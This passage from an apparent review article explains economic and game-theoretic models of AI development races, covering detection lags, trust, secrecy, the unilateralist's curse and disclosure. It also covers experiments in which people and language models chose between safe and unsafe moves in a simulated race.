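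Full information about conduct limits the race in this model, but the limit can still be high, and competition still makes the race more dangerous. In one of the paper's examples, the firms divide a prize according to who is ahead, and the rate of disaster starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially with the technology level. With the main parameter values, a firm whose rival never advanced would stop at a level of about 1.9, where the rate of disaster is 0.43. Two rivals who see each other perfectly can go on to about 3.5, where the rate is 0.8.

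### When news of a stop arrives late

Fudenberg and Koh then delay the news. After a firm stops, its rival finds out at a random time, with arrival rate *ω*, so the average detection lag is 1/*ω*. The rival learns that the firm has stopped, but not when. Before the news arrives, the rival can't tell whether the firm is still racing or has already stopped.

If a firm stops first, its profits shrink until its rival learns that it has stopped, because its technology stands still while the rival's improves. The danger also continues during this time, because the rival is still advancing. Stopping first is worthwhile only if the news is likely to reach the rival before too much harm is done.

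The numerical example starts at the point where each firm would like to stop if the other did. A firm's profits grow at rate *α* = 0.5 with its own progress and shrink at rate *β* = 0.25 with its rival's. A disaster occurs at rate *λ* = 1 while either firm is racing, and firms discount the future at rate *r* = 0.1. As a multiple of current profits, a joint stop is worth 1/*r* = 10 to each firm, while racing forever is worth 1/(*r* + *λ* − *α* + *β*), or about 1.18. If one firm stops first, its rival races until it hears the news, so the value of stopping first depends on that lag.

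| Average detection lag | Value of stopping first | Value of racing for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.96 | 1.18 |
| 15 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| 5 | 1.94 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 4.68 | 1.18 |
| None | 10 | 1.18 |

If the average lag exceeds 15 time units, racing forever is self-enforcing. Each firm races because the other does, even though both would be more than eight times better off if they stopped together. Joint stopping is still possible at these lags, but it isn't guaranteed. If the lag is shorter than 15, a firm gains by stopping even if its rival intends to race, so the race doesn't go on forever in any equilibrium.

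The longest average lag that rules out endless racing in this example is (*λ* − *α* + *β*)/(*rα*). It is shorter when firms are more impatient or gain more from further progress, and longer when the technology is more dangerous. At *λ* = 2 it would be 35.

A lag of 15 is long in this model, because disaster comes after one time unit on average while the firms race. A firm that stops first has only a one-in-sixteen chance of surviving until its rival hears. It is still willing to stop because safety is worth so much more than the race. The example suggests that rather slow news may be enough, provided the firms know the danger is this great and believe each other to be rational.

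Even with faster news, firms don't stop immediately. Each would rather stop second, because it gains a little ground before it hears that the other has stopped. This creates a war of attrition, in which each holds out hoping the other will stop first. A shorter lag reduces the advantage of stopping second, while the harm from both racing stays large, so the firms don't hold out for long. Fudenberg and Koh show that when news is fast enough, the expected overshoot past the ceiling is at most roughly proportional to the average lag.

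### When firms doubt each other

The results so far assume that each firm knows its rival is rational and would stop if it learned that the firm had stopped. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a rival may be a "crazy" type that never stops, for example because its managers don't believe in the danger. They measure trust by the odds that the rival is rational. Odds of 0.09 mean a firm gives its rival about an 8% chance of being rational.

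Firms can now coordinate in two ways. They can stop together on an agreed day, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows. Faster news makes it more attractive to stop first, because a rational rival will follow sooner. But it also gives a firm more reason to break an agreement to stop together. The firm can keep racing past the agreed day until it has proof that its rival has stopped, and it loses little by waiting if the proof comes quickly.

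The table shows what each course is worth at odds of 0.09, with the other numbers unchanged. The values come from the preprint's formulas.

| Average detection lag | Stop together | Wait for proof | Stop first | Race for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

When the lag is 3.3, stopping on the agreed day is better than waiting for proof that the rival has stopped, so an agreement to stop together can hold. When the lag falls to 1, waiting is better, so neither firm stops first and every equilibrium ends in disaster. When the lag falls to 0.5, stopping first is slightly better than racing forever, so endless racing is no longer certain. Fudenberg and Koh put the two turning points at *ω* of about 0.43 and 1.79, which correspond to average lags of about 2.3 and 0.56. Between these points, conduct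 is visible enough to break the agreement but not visible enough to make stopping first worthwhile.

This is the strongest argument in these models for keeping conduct hidden, since a government that improved monitoring a little could make two distrustful firms worse off. But the argument is narrow, because in this example the reversal happens only if each firm thinks there is a roughly 7% to 12% chance that its rival is rational. With more trust, faster news never makes endless racing certain, and with less, an agreement to stop together can't hold at any lag the analysis covers.

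The recovery at short lags is weak too. At a lag of 0.5, the preprint's upper bound on the chance that two rational firms race forever is still 90%, and even instant news lowers it only to 30%. Low trust is a bigger problem here than slow news, because at odds of 0.09 the chance that both firms are rational is below 1%, so at least one of them will almost certainly never stop.

The example also violates Fudenberg and Koh's condition that *r* be larger than *α* − *β* in this part of the model. Raising *r* from 0.1 to 0.3 satisfies the condition. The formulas then give the same reversal for firms that put the chance of a rational rival between about 16% and 27%, and the longest lag that rules out endless racing between trusting firms falls from 15 to 5. The pattern is the same after the correction, but the particular figures are not very reliable.

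### Slowing down without stopping

A laboratory that pauses can usually start again. Fudenberg and Koh note that their ceiling no longer applies if it can, because firms could use the threat of resuming either to keep a race going or to support an earlier stop. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a second preprint by Fudenberg and Koh from September 2026, lets each firm choose any speed from zero to full speed and change it at any time. Safety research advances at a steady speed *g*, slower than full speed. There is no risk while the leading firm's capability is at or below the level that safety research can handle. Above that level, a disaster may end both firms' profits, and pausing doesn't remove the danger until safety catches up.

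Two firms that pace move forward together at speed *g* and face no risk. Two firms that race keep getting further ahead of safety. Suppose the hazard (the rate at which disaster strikes) is the same at every point above the safety threshold, with *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5. If both firms pace for ever, each gets 1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)) = 0.40 relative to current profits. If both race for ever, each gets 1/(*r* − *α* + *β* + hazard). A firm that paces for ever while its rival races gets 1/(*r* + *β* − *gα*) = 0.33.

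What the firms do depends on how these three values compare:

- **Hazard below 0.5:** racing is worth more than 0.40, so either firm would leave a pacing arrangement, and permanent pacing is not an equilibrium.
- **Hazard between 0.5 and 1:** racing is worth less than mutual pacing but more than pacing alone. Each firm paces if it expects the other to pace and races if it expects the other to race, so both outcomes are possible.
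- **Hazard above 1:** racing is worth less than 0.33. A firm would sooner fall behind than race, so mutual racing is no longer an equilibrium.

In the middle range, the firms' own profits and the danger they share create a stag hunt. In general, this range runs from (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) to (1 − *g*)*α*. Faster safety research lowers both limits. If *g* were 0.8 instead of 0.5, the limits would be 0.2 and 0.4, so a hazard of 0.9 would rule out mutual racing. Firms count only their own lost profits when they weigh the hazard. If they also counted the harm to everyone else, they would start pacing at lower levels of risk.

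These ranges describe firms that begin level with each other and with safety. Firms already too far past the threshold may not find it worthwhile to wait. At a hazard of 0.9, the formulas imply that two level firms will pause to let safety catch up only if that takes less than about 0.12 time units. If they have raced past the threshold for longer than that, they prefer to keep racing, so an arrangement to pace that works well at the start of a race may be useless a little later.

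### How long a lag pacing can survive

To study secrecy, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm sees its rival's capability only when the rival deploys it, a fixed time *L* after developing it. A firm can't see its rival's speed directly and has to infer it from what the rival has built. Hiding capability levels lowers the risk in some one-shot models, but here it also hides cheating.

A grim trigger again sustains pacing. Each firm paces until it sees that the other has raced, and then races forever. A firm that cheats has *L* time units to build a lead before its rival responds. Both firms then race at full speed, so the rival never closes the gap.

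At a hazard of 0.9, the value of cheating can be worked out from the preprint's formula. While the rival still paces, the cheat's profits are higher than they would be in an open race. With the risk and the discounting included, cheating is worth

1/2.4 − (1/2.4 − 1/2.9) × exp(−2.4*L*).

With no lag this is 1/2.9, or 0.345, the value of an open race. It rises with *L* towards 0.417, and reaches 0.40, the value of pacing, when *L* is about 0.61. This is *L*\*, the longest lag at which pacing holds. If the firms take longer than that to deploy, each would rather cheat, and pacing collapses. The time units don't correspond to a fixed number of months or years, but for comparison, a firm above the safety threshold would have a disaster after 1.1 units on average.

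*L*\* changes a great deal with the hazard:

| Hazard above the safety threshold | Value of mutual racing | Longest lag that pacing survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.370 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.61 |
| 0.99 | 0.334 | 1.50 |
| 1 or more | 0.333 or less | No limit |

Secrecy does the most damage when the hazard is moderate. When the hazard is low, pacing fails whatever the firms can see. When it is high, pacing can survive any lag, because a firm would rather pace even if its rival races. In between, pacing depends on how soon each firm learns what the other has built. With any lag, mutual racing is also an equilibrium at every hazard, by the weaker test of equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh use, so short lags allow pacing but don't ensure it.

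The temptation to cheat is small in this example. Even if its rival never found out, a firm that cheated would get 0.417 instead of 0.40, a gain of about 4%. A modest penalty could offset that gain, so secrecy need not prevent restraint where some other institution changes the payoffs. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the lag by having outside evaluators follow a firm's internal progress.

### Danger that doesn't go away

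In both preprints, greater danger makes restraint easier to sustain, since firms have more to gain from avoiding disaster. This depends on restraint bringing safety. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh also consider a technology that, once built, remains just as dangerous after everyone stops developing it. A firm then bears the existing risk whether or not it stops, so only the additional risk from going further counts against racing.

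A severe but constant risk would not stop such a race. Raising the risk by the same amount at every level of technology would prolong it, because firms that already expect disaster have little left to protect. When the risk is constant, news that a rival has stopped gives a firm much less reason to follow, because the firm still has one fewer competitor but is not safe.

### More than two firms

The models in both preprints have only two firms. Fudenberg and Koh note that the ceiling in *Racing to Ruin* extends to any number of firms if all of them see every stop immediately. Each firm that stops knows that those still racing will see it, down to the last firm, which prefers to stop anyway.

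Delays probably make this chain much weaker. If a firm stops first and five rivals hear of it independently, the last rival hears after 2.3 times the average lag. The danger continues until then, because one racing firm is enough to cause a disaster. A firm that is willing to stop first against one rival may refuse against five.

The problem may be even worse in a large industry. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (2014) considers games in which the signals are so noisy that no single player's behaviour changes them much. With many players, every equilibrium then stays close to what the players would do in a single round, which in a prisoner's dilemma means cutting corners. The theorem has little bearing on a race between three or four large laboratories that watch each other closely. It is more worrying for an industry of several hundred small laboratories,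 where nobody would notice if one more cut corners.

### Paying for news, and what else it reveals

News of a rival's conduct is free in these models, but a real government has to pay for inspectors and satellites to catch a secret programme. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), also a preprint, adds that cost to a model of two countries that agree to pause AI development. The trailing country starts six months behind and, if it cheated, would need twelve months to catch up with the paused leader. The leader would have those twelve months, less the time it takes to act, to respond.

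The time available to respond to cheating shrinks during the pause, even if nobody cheats. Computing power keeps growing, so a secret programme started later makes faster progress. By month 24, the country behind would need only 5.7 months to catch up. The less time there is to respond, the more monitoring it takes to deter cheating. Neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains from the agreement. In Gan's main example, the two countries can sustain the pause until month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out a pause from the start.

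Gan's figures depend on assumed payoffs and an invented scenario, so the dates are not forecasts. More generally, a detection lag that is short enough when an agreement begins may be too long a year or two later. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, by contrast, the lag that firms can tolerate stays the same throughout.

Their models also leave out the spread of know-how. In Gan's example, the trailing country gets about 81% of its initial progress from methods that spread from the leader. Reducing that spread makes catching up take longer, which gives the leader more time to respond to cheating. Withholding know-how and revealing what each country is doing could therefore work together in such a race.

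It can be hard to reveal a laboratory's conduct without also revealing its know-how, since inspectors who examine its training runs might learn how it trains its models. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, and acknowledges that the model omits the security risk of being watched. If inspections passed on enough know-how to speed up the trailing country, they would give earlier warning of cheating but leave less time to act on it.

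## Whether secrecy holds, and what a delay buys

In the models so far, each actor's behavior follows from a fixed assumption about what it can see. In a real race, information stays secret only if everyone who holds it continues to want to keep it secret. Some holders disclose it because they think the public would benefit, and others because disclosure helps them compete.

### One holder is enough

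Suppose five laboratories have each found the same dangerous method, and each has an independent 10% chance of publishing it. The chance that all five stay silent is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one publishes is 41%. With twenty laboratories, it rises to 88%. If each of *N* laboratories publishes with probability *p*, the chance of publication is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, derive this formula and show that people may disclose harmful information even without a selfish motive. Everyone in their model wants what is best for all, but nobody knows whether publication would do good or harm. Each holder's estimate is right on average but subject to random error. Whoever has the most favourable estimate decides the outcome, and the more holders there are, the further that estimate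 tends to lie above the truth. If publication would do one unit of harm and the errors have a standard deviation of one unit, a single holder publishes by mistake 16% of the time, while at least one of five does so 58% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated the item's value.

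One of their examples is the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had decided to keep it secret. Staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, then worked out the mechanism and published it. They thought that nuclear secrecy kept policy in the hands of a security elite, and that ending it was worth the risk of helping countries that wanted the bomb.

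Holders can avoid the curse by deciding together. If five holders vote and each has a 10% chance of misjudging the matter, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time. Holders who can't consult each other can require a larger estimated benefit before acting. In a version of the model where the initiative is as likely to be good as bad, each of four holders should act only if the estimated benefit is more than one standard deviation of the errors. Both remedies are awkward in a race, because laboratories that hide their discoveries can't tell who else should have a vote or how many others to allow for. National laws can bind the laboratories in one country, but Bostrom and colleagues note that the decision then passes to whichever nation takes the most favourable view.

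The formula also assumes that holders decide independently. Five laboratories that rely on the same safety report may all be reassured by it or all be alarmed, which brings the chance of disclosure back towards 10%.

A forum post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, makes another objection to the idea, citing a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that history does not clearly favour conformity. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with his clearance would presumably have voted against it. But they add that people may remember lone actors' successes better than their failures, and that past scholars were often too deferential for other reasons, so a bias towards acting alone may have offset that deference. This dispute is about whether leaks do harm, and it gives no reason to expect fewer of them.

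### Silence as a sign of weakness

A leader may also want to reveal its progress, because rivals who see that they are far behind may give up. Angenendt, Ganglmair and Oh (2021) study a choice of this kind in *Strategic Information Disclosure*. In many countries, a patent application stays secret for at least eighteen months unless the applicant announces it sooner. In their model, an applicant who announces early loses an informational advantage in the short run but may deter a rival's research in the long run.

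Once some actors gain by revealing their capability levels, rivals can draw conclusions about those that stay silent. Suppose laboratories have capability scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, can prove their scores without effort or expense, and all want to look strong. If everyone is silent, rivals assume that each laboratory scores 50, the average, so every laboratory above 50 gains by proving its score. Rivals then assume that a silent laboratory scores 25, the average of those below 50, so laboratories between 25 and 50 reveal their scores too. This continues until only the weakest laboratory has nothing to gain by revealing its score. Economists call this process unravelling and associate it with work by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom in 1981. A voluntary agreement to keep capability levels private would collapse in the same way, starting with the strongest laboratory.

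Unravelling stops early if disclosure harms the laboratory that discloses. Suppose a demonstration gives away some know-how, and a laboratory counts that loss as 10 points. Laboratories that score below 20 then stay silent. Rivals assume that a silent laboratory scores 10, and a laboratory that scores 20 would gain nothing from a demonstration, because losing 10 points would also leave it with 10.

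The process also depends on proof, since rivals learn nothing from a laboratory that merely claims a score of 90. But proof can be easy to provide. Lindsey's *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* (2015) gives examples of leaders who credibly revealed their strength while giving up little. During difficult negotiations in 1887, for instance, Bismarck showed the Russian ambassador his secret treaty with Austria. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Impact of Financial Disclosure on Firm Innovation* (2025) argues that regulators may not need to require disclosure where firms can make credible disclosures voluntarily.

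When laboratories want to look weak, unravelling would require the weakest to prove their weakness. A laboratory can prove that it has built a system by demonstrating it, but it can't easily prove that it has nothing better in reserve. Secrecy is therefore more likely to last when actors want to hide strength than when they want to hide weakness.

### Hiding progress so that rivals don't hurry

A firm may want to hide its strength because a rival that saw it close to finishing would rush to finish first. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011), in *Preemption Games with Private Information*, model this with two firms. Each firm improves an invention through random discoveries, pays to stay in the race, and can end the race at any time by patenting what it has. The firm that patents first gets more than the other, so a firm that waits may get a better invention but risks its rival patenting first.

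Suppose each firm can see the other's progress. Both would like another year of work, but A is ready to patent in December. B sees this and plans to patent in November, A foresees that and plans for October, and so on. In the model, both end up trying to patent at the same early moment. (Hopenhayn and Squintani also call this unravelling, though here the firms bring forward their patents rather than disclose their scores.)

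If progress is secret, neither firm knows whether the other is close to patenting, so each has less reason to move first. Each firm patents once its invention reaches a certain value, and that value falls as the race goes on, because each becomes more afraid that the other is about to patent. Hopenhayn and Squintani prove that, under certain conditions on the payoffs, the race lasts longer on average than it would if progress were public. It may still end too soon. When the winner's invention doesn't affect the loser's payoff, the firms stop earlier than they would if they pooled their information and shared the proceeds.

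*Potential competition in preemption games* (Bobtcheff and Mariotti, 2012) finds a similar benefit when a firm doesn't know whether it has a competitor at all. Each competitor enters at a random, secret time, and private information tends to reduce the profit that firms lose by rushing.

Hopenhayn and Squintani note, as possible evidence, that mechanical and chemical firms take out many patents that others seldom cite, while computer and communications firms take out fewer patents, which others cite more often. They suggest that researchers in older fields know more about what their rivals are working on. The pattern fits the model, but these industries differ in many other ways that could explain it.

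Patenting too soon resembles releasing a product before testing is complete, so these models support hiding capability levels in some races. Fudenberg and Koh, by contrast, find that hidden progress can make pacing harder to sustain. The results differ because the first patent ends the race in the patent models, so nobody can respond to it, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model the race continues after a rival moves, and the prospect of a response keeps firms careful. Hiding progress is therefore most promising when one irreversible step decides the race.

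### Hiding a breakthrough

Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, study a firm that makes a breakthrough partway through a race. Two firms compete for a prize, and each can develop the product with an old method or look for a faster one. One of their examples is the COVID-19 vaccine race, in which some firms used an established technique and others worked on messenger RNA.

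Suppose the old method takes five years on average, while the new one takes an average of two and a half years to find and another year to use. Both firms start by looking for the new method. If A finds it first and B knows this, B's best response is to switch to the old method, which gives it a 17% chance of winning, against 14% if it keeps searching. If A hides the breakthrough, B keeps searching and A's chance of winning rises from 83% to 86%, even though B would not have copied the new method.

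A could instead patent the method and sell B a licence. Both would then use it, and the product would arrive after another six months on average, compared with about ten if A keeps the method secret. But B would learn from the patent application that A has the method, so B could refuse the licence and keep using the old method, which limits what A can charge.

A's choice depends partly on what happens if B discovers the method independently. Many patent systems have a prior-use defence, which lets a firm keep using something it had already developed when a rival patents it. If this defence always succeeds, Kim and Poggi's formulas imply that in this example A will share the method when the prize is worth less than 29 years of one firm's running costs, and hide it when the prize is worth more. If the defence succeeds no more than 75% of the time, sharing is an equilibrium however large the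 prize, because a firm that hides the method may lose the right to use it if a rival patents it.

A very large prize therefore tends to produce secrecy without any rule requiring it. In the example, secrecy lengthens the whole race from about 21 months to 25, because B spends part of it looking for something A already has. The model doesn't include a choice about safety, so firms can't use the extra time to be more careful.

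### States that keep each other guessing

Secrecy that benefits each side can also harm both. *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008) models two states that begin with no private information, invest in arms, and then bargain. If they fail to agree, they fight, and the outcome depends on both sides' strength. Each state has an incentive to keep the other guessing about how much it has armed, even though the uncertainty creates a risk of war. A rival that knew a state's exact strength could offer just enough to avoid a fight, but one that has to guess may offer more than it needs to, or offer too little and start a war.

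*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2013) compares open and secret arming. If a state's investment in arms is fully visible, the threat of a preventive attack deters it from arming quickly, and peace holds. If the investment can go undetected, the state may hope to finish arming before its adversary can react. The adversary knows this and may attack without firm evidence that the state has armed. In both models the two sides would be safer with less secrecy, but neither has reason to give it up alone. Actors' willingness to keep secrets is therefore poor evidence that secrecy makes their race safer.

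### The case for withholding know-how

The strongest argument for restriction is that actors who lack the know-how to build a technology can't race to build it, and those who acquire it slowly may fall far enough behind for the leader to relax. Bostrom (2017) applies this argument to advanced AI in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He argues that if all developers have the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, so more of them will be near the front when the race reaches its final stage.

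Suppose making an AI system controllable takes six months of work that can begin only when the rest of the system is complete. A laboratory with a year's lead can do this work and still finish first. If published methods have cut its lead to three months, doing the work would let a rival overtake it, and that rival may be less careful. A lead also helps if safety makes a system less effective. A laboratory far ahead could for a while use a safe system that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, but a laboratory in a close race probably could not. In the one-shot models, too, a wider gap usually lets the leader be more careful.

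Keeping some actors out also reduces the chance that one of the remaining competitors is reckless. Bostrom expects a large enough pool of competitors to contain at least one that would go ahead without adequate safeguards. If each competitor independently has a 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 41% in a pool of five and 19% in a pool of two.

Openness may also speed up AI development and leave less time to prepare, though Bostrom expects this effect to be modest. Safety could still fall behind, because safety researchers would probably share their work anyway and so would gain less from greater openness than everyone else. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) supports the link between openness and speed with a model of how innovators set new records. Innovators can improve the best solution piece by piece if it is public, but if it is secret, most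 of them must refine weaker solutions or try to surpass it in one leap without seeing it. In the model, records accumulate more slowly under secrecy, but in larger leaps. Slower progress leaves more time for safety work, though a large leap may give rivals and regulators less warning.

Bostrom weighs these benefits against several drawbacks. Secrecy slows the spread of useful technology, such as AI-enabled vehicles that might reduce the roughly 1.2 million road deaths worldwide each year. It also makes one small group more likely to capture the benefits of advanced AI. Elon Musk gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI, arguing that the best protection against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible. Bostrom replies that several AI systems would not necessarily keep each other in check, particularly if openness had led their developers to use the same flawed code.

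Secrecy could also attract more entrants, money and effort to the race, even as it makes catching up harder. Bostrom notes that firms earn more from ideas they can keep to themselves, and that this encourages them to invest in research. Researchers also make secrecy hard to maintain, because many prefer employers who let them publish and build a reputation, and they take ideas with them when they change jobs.

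Bostrom reaches no general verdict on openness. He thinks openness about safety measures and goals is probably beneficial, while openness about source code, scientific methods and possibly capabilities could intensify the race. He also favours letting outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans. This combination is more promising than general secrecy because it hides the know-how that helps rivals catch up while still letting outsiders inspect some of a laboratory's conduct.

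The argument for withholding know-how shows only that a leader could be careful without losing its lead. The leader might instead use a one-year lead to build a two-year lead. It also has to know that it is ahead, so withholding know-how may work better if laboratories can see each other's capability levels. However, Bostrom doubts that openness about capabilities is safe.

### How long the secret lasts

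Rivals can discover a method independently. IPWatchdog's *How Patent Races Impact Innovation* (2020) describes how Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patents for the telephone on the same day, and reports research that found patent races to be common. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium fission could produce a chain reaction, and at first vowed to tell nobody. As Bostrom and colleagues recount, he correctly assumed that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments. When war broke out, he told his colleagues because he feared that Germany was working on a bomb.

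Suppose a leader withholds a method that each of four rivals would take two years on average to rediscover. The rivals work independently, and each one's chance of succeeding in the next month stays the same however long it has searched. Each rival's discovery rate is one half per year, so their combined rate is two per year, and the first of them finds the method after six months on average.

| Rivals searching | Average time until the first finds it | Chance that none finds it within a year |
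|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 months | 61% |
| 2 | 12 months | 37% |
| 4 | 6 months | 14% |
| 8 | 3 months | 2% |

The leader's advantage may outlast the first rediscovery. If every rival that finds the method also keeps it secret, the second of the four finds it on average eight months after the first, the third a year after the second, and the fourth two years after the third. The slowest rival takes just over four years in all. But any rival that finds the method might publish it, which would give it to the remaining rivals at once.

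Several things could shorten the delay. If leaks alone would reveal the method once a year on average, the secret would last four months rather than six. If instead rivals learned where to look from news of the leader's success and doubled their speed, it would last three. Rediscovery may also speed up as better tools become available to everyone. The estimate assumes that rivals succeed or fail independently, and it could be off in either direction. Rivals that build on the same published work may succeed at about the same time or get stuck on the same problem.

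### What has to happen in the meantime

Whether six months is long enough depends on what the leader needs it for. The leader has a 61% chance of finishing its remaining safety tests before any of the four rivals finds the method if the tests take three months, and a 14% chance if they take a year. In a race among many actors, the delay has to produce something that still matters after the secret is out, such as a cheaper way to make the technology safe, a working system of inspection, or an agreement with penalties. Otherwise, each laboratory returns to the payoffs it faced before.

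American microbiologists used a delay more successfully in the 1970s, though they paused research rather than withholding information. In mid-1974 a large group of them agreed to stop work on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held for well under a year, until the Asilomar Conference in February 1975, where they agreed on new guidelines for resuming the research.

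## Experiments and market evidence on seeing what rivals do

The models so far assume that actors work out the consequences of what they know and act on them. People in a race may follow simpler rules, such as copying the leader or repeating a rival's last move. To isolate the effect of information, an experiment must keep the payoffs the same and vary only what the players see. The closest experiment to a race over safety doesn't do this, so the evidence on information comes from climate games, laboratory markets, and one real industry.

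### A race between people

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, reports an experiment in which people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, played in pairs as rival companies. In each round, both companies chose at the same time between a Safe move, worth one step of progress, and an Unsafe move, worth one and a half. They also earned a small amount every round: 1 unit each if both played Safe, 2 each if both played Unsafe, and 2.4 for the Unsafe player and 0.6 for the Safe player if they chose differently. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, which gives an average length of nine rounds.

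The company with more steps at the end won 100 units (worth £2), and tied companies got 50 each. A winner then risked a setback that would wipe out everything it had earned. The probability of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment. A company that lost the race faced no setback.

The table shows average earnings for some simple ways of playing a nine-round race, calculated from these rules.

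| Maximum risk | Each company, if both always play Safe | Each company, if both always play Unsafe | A company that plays Unsafe once against a rival that always plays Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

At a maximum risk of 10%, there is no race to the bottom, because two reckless companies earn slightly more than two careful ones. At 60% and 90%, constant recklessness ruins both companies. But a single Unsafe move is still enough to beat a careful rival, and it earns almost as much at 90% as at 10%.

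The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. They played Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. The researchers had preregistered a prediction that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. They added the 10% treatment later. A person's willingness to gamble, measured before the race, didn't predict Unsafe play either. An occasional Unsafe move still let players get in front at little risk, which may be one reason the higher maximum made so little difference (see the last column of the table).

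The rival's last move was a better predictor. Among people who had just played Safe, the odds of playing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. This estimate comes from an exploratory analysis, and the size of the effect is uncertain. In another of the paper's analyses, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout the race, the odds were only 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

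The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just played Safe, each step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of an Unsafe move, but this effect is barely significant, and it isn't significant when each player's first move is excluded. Among players who had just played Unsafe, those who were ahead were slightly more likely to play Unsafe again, perhaps because reckless play had put them ahead. The researchers warn against reading any of these associations as cause and effect.

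Both players always saw each other's last move, earnings, accumulated risk and progress, so the experiment shows how visible conduct might spread corner-cutting but doesn't test a restriction on information. The same estimates also imply that people who saw a rival play Safe were more likely to play Safe themselves. Hiding moves would remove this response as well as the response to seeing Unsafe. People chose Unsafe 58% of the time overall, so they saw Unsafe more often than Safe. If they had seen nothing, they would have had to guess, and they might have overestimated how often their rivals played Unsafe. Running the same race with half the pairs unable to see each other's moves would help settle whether hiding them reduces corner-cutting.

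The researchers conclude that policy should reduce the pressure to match unsafe behaviour, for instance through transparency and monitoring, but their experiment doesn't test these measures. It also leaves out disasters that harm both companies, since one company's setback doesn't harm its rival.

Running the missing experiment with language models instead of people would be a poor guide to how people respond to hidden moves. *Humans Are More Diverse*, from August 2026, tested seven models in the two-player game. Over the first five rounds, people played Unsafe 56% of the time, while the models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. People also varied more. Their play included all eleven of the common patterns the researchers identified, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's races fell into only three. In a separate check, an eighth model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules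 correctly 97% of the time but correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time.

### Not knowing where the danger begins

Actors in a race may be uncertain about the danger as well as about each other. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) studied uncertainty about the danger, using groups whose members could each make a sacrifice to help avert a shared loss. The loss occurred if the group as a whole did too little. They found that successful collective action was "virtually assured" when participants knew exactly how much was enough. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no real difference, but cooperation collapsed when participants were unsure how much was enough.

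An example shows why the two kinds of uncertainty differ. Suppose ten countries have 20 tokens each, and a disaster will cost each country the equivalent of 30 tokens unless together they give up at least 100. If nine countries give 10 each, the tenth will also give 10 to avoid losing 30. If the other nine give nothing, the tenth can't reach 100 alone, so it has no reason to give. This is a stag hunt, and the countries need only be confident that the others will contribute. Barrett describes agreements in such cases as enforced by nature, because a country that drops out brings the disaster on itself.

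Now suppose the amount needed is equally likely to be anything from 50 to 150 tokens. Within that range, each token given lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth 0.3 tokens to the country that gives it and 3 tokens to all ten together. The game changes from a stag hunt to a prisoner's dilemma, because each country does best to give nothing whatever the others do, although all of them would be better off if each gave 15. If instead the countries know that 100 tokens are enough but think the loss could be either 20 or 40, the average loss is still 30, and the game remains a stag hunt.

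In the example, the change happens when the range of possible thresholds is 30 tokens wide. If the range is narrower than that, each token lowers the chance of disaster by more than one part in thirty, so a country gains by giving as long as the others give enough to bring the total into the range. Research that narrowed the range from 35 tokens to 25 would therefore turn the dilemma back into a stag hunt, but narrowing it from 100 to 50 would not. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested a prediction of this kind in the laboratory and found that behaviour changed sharply around the dividing line.

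These results point in the opposite direction from the one-shot race models, in which teams are most careful when they know nothing about capability levels, even their own. They differ because not knowing who is ahead keeps a team from choosing a small cut in safety to beat a particular rival, while not knowing where the danger starts lets it hope that its own small cut won't matter.

Players in the climate experiments could not remove the uncertainty they faced, but in a real race some of the uncertainty may come from secrecy. If laboratories keep their accidents and failed safety tests secret, each one knows less about the common danger than all of them know together. The experiments suggest that sharing these reports could help, though perhaps only if the laboratories share enough to cross the dividing line. It is unclear how far this would apply to a race, because the participants were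 trying to avoid a loss and could not win a prize by doing less than the others.

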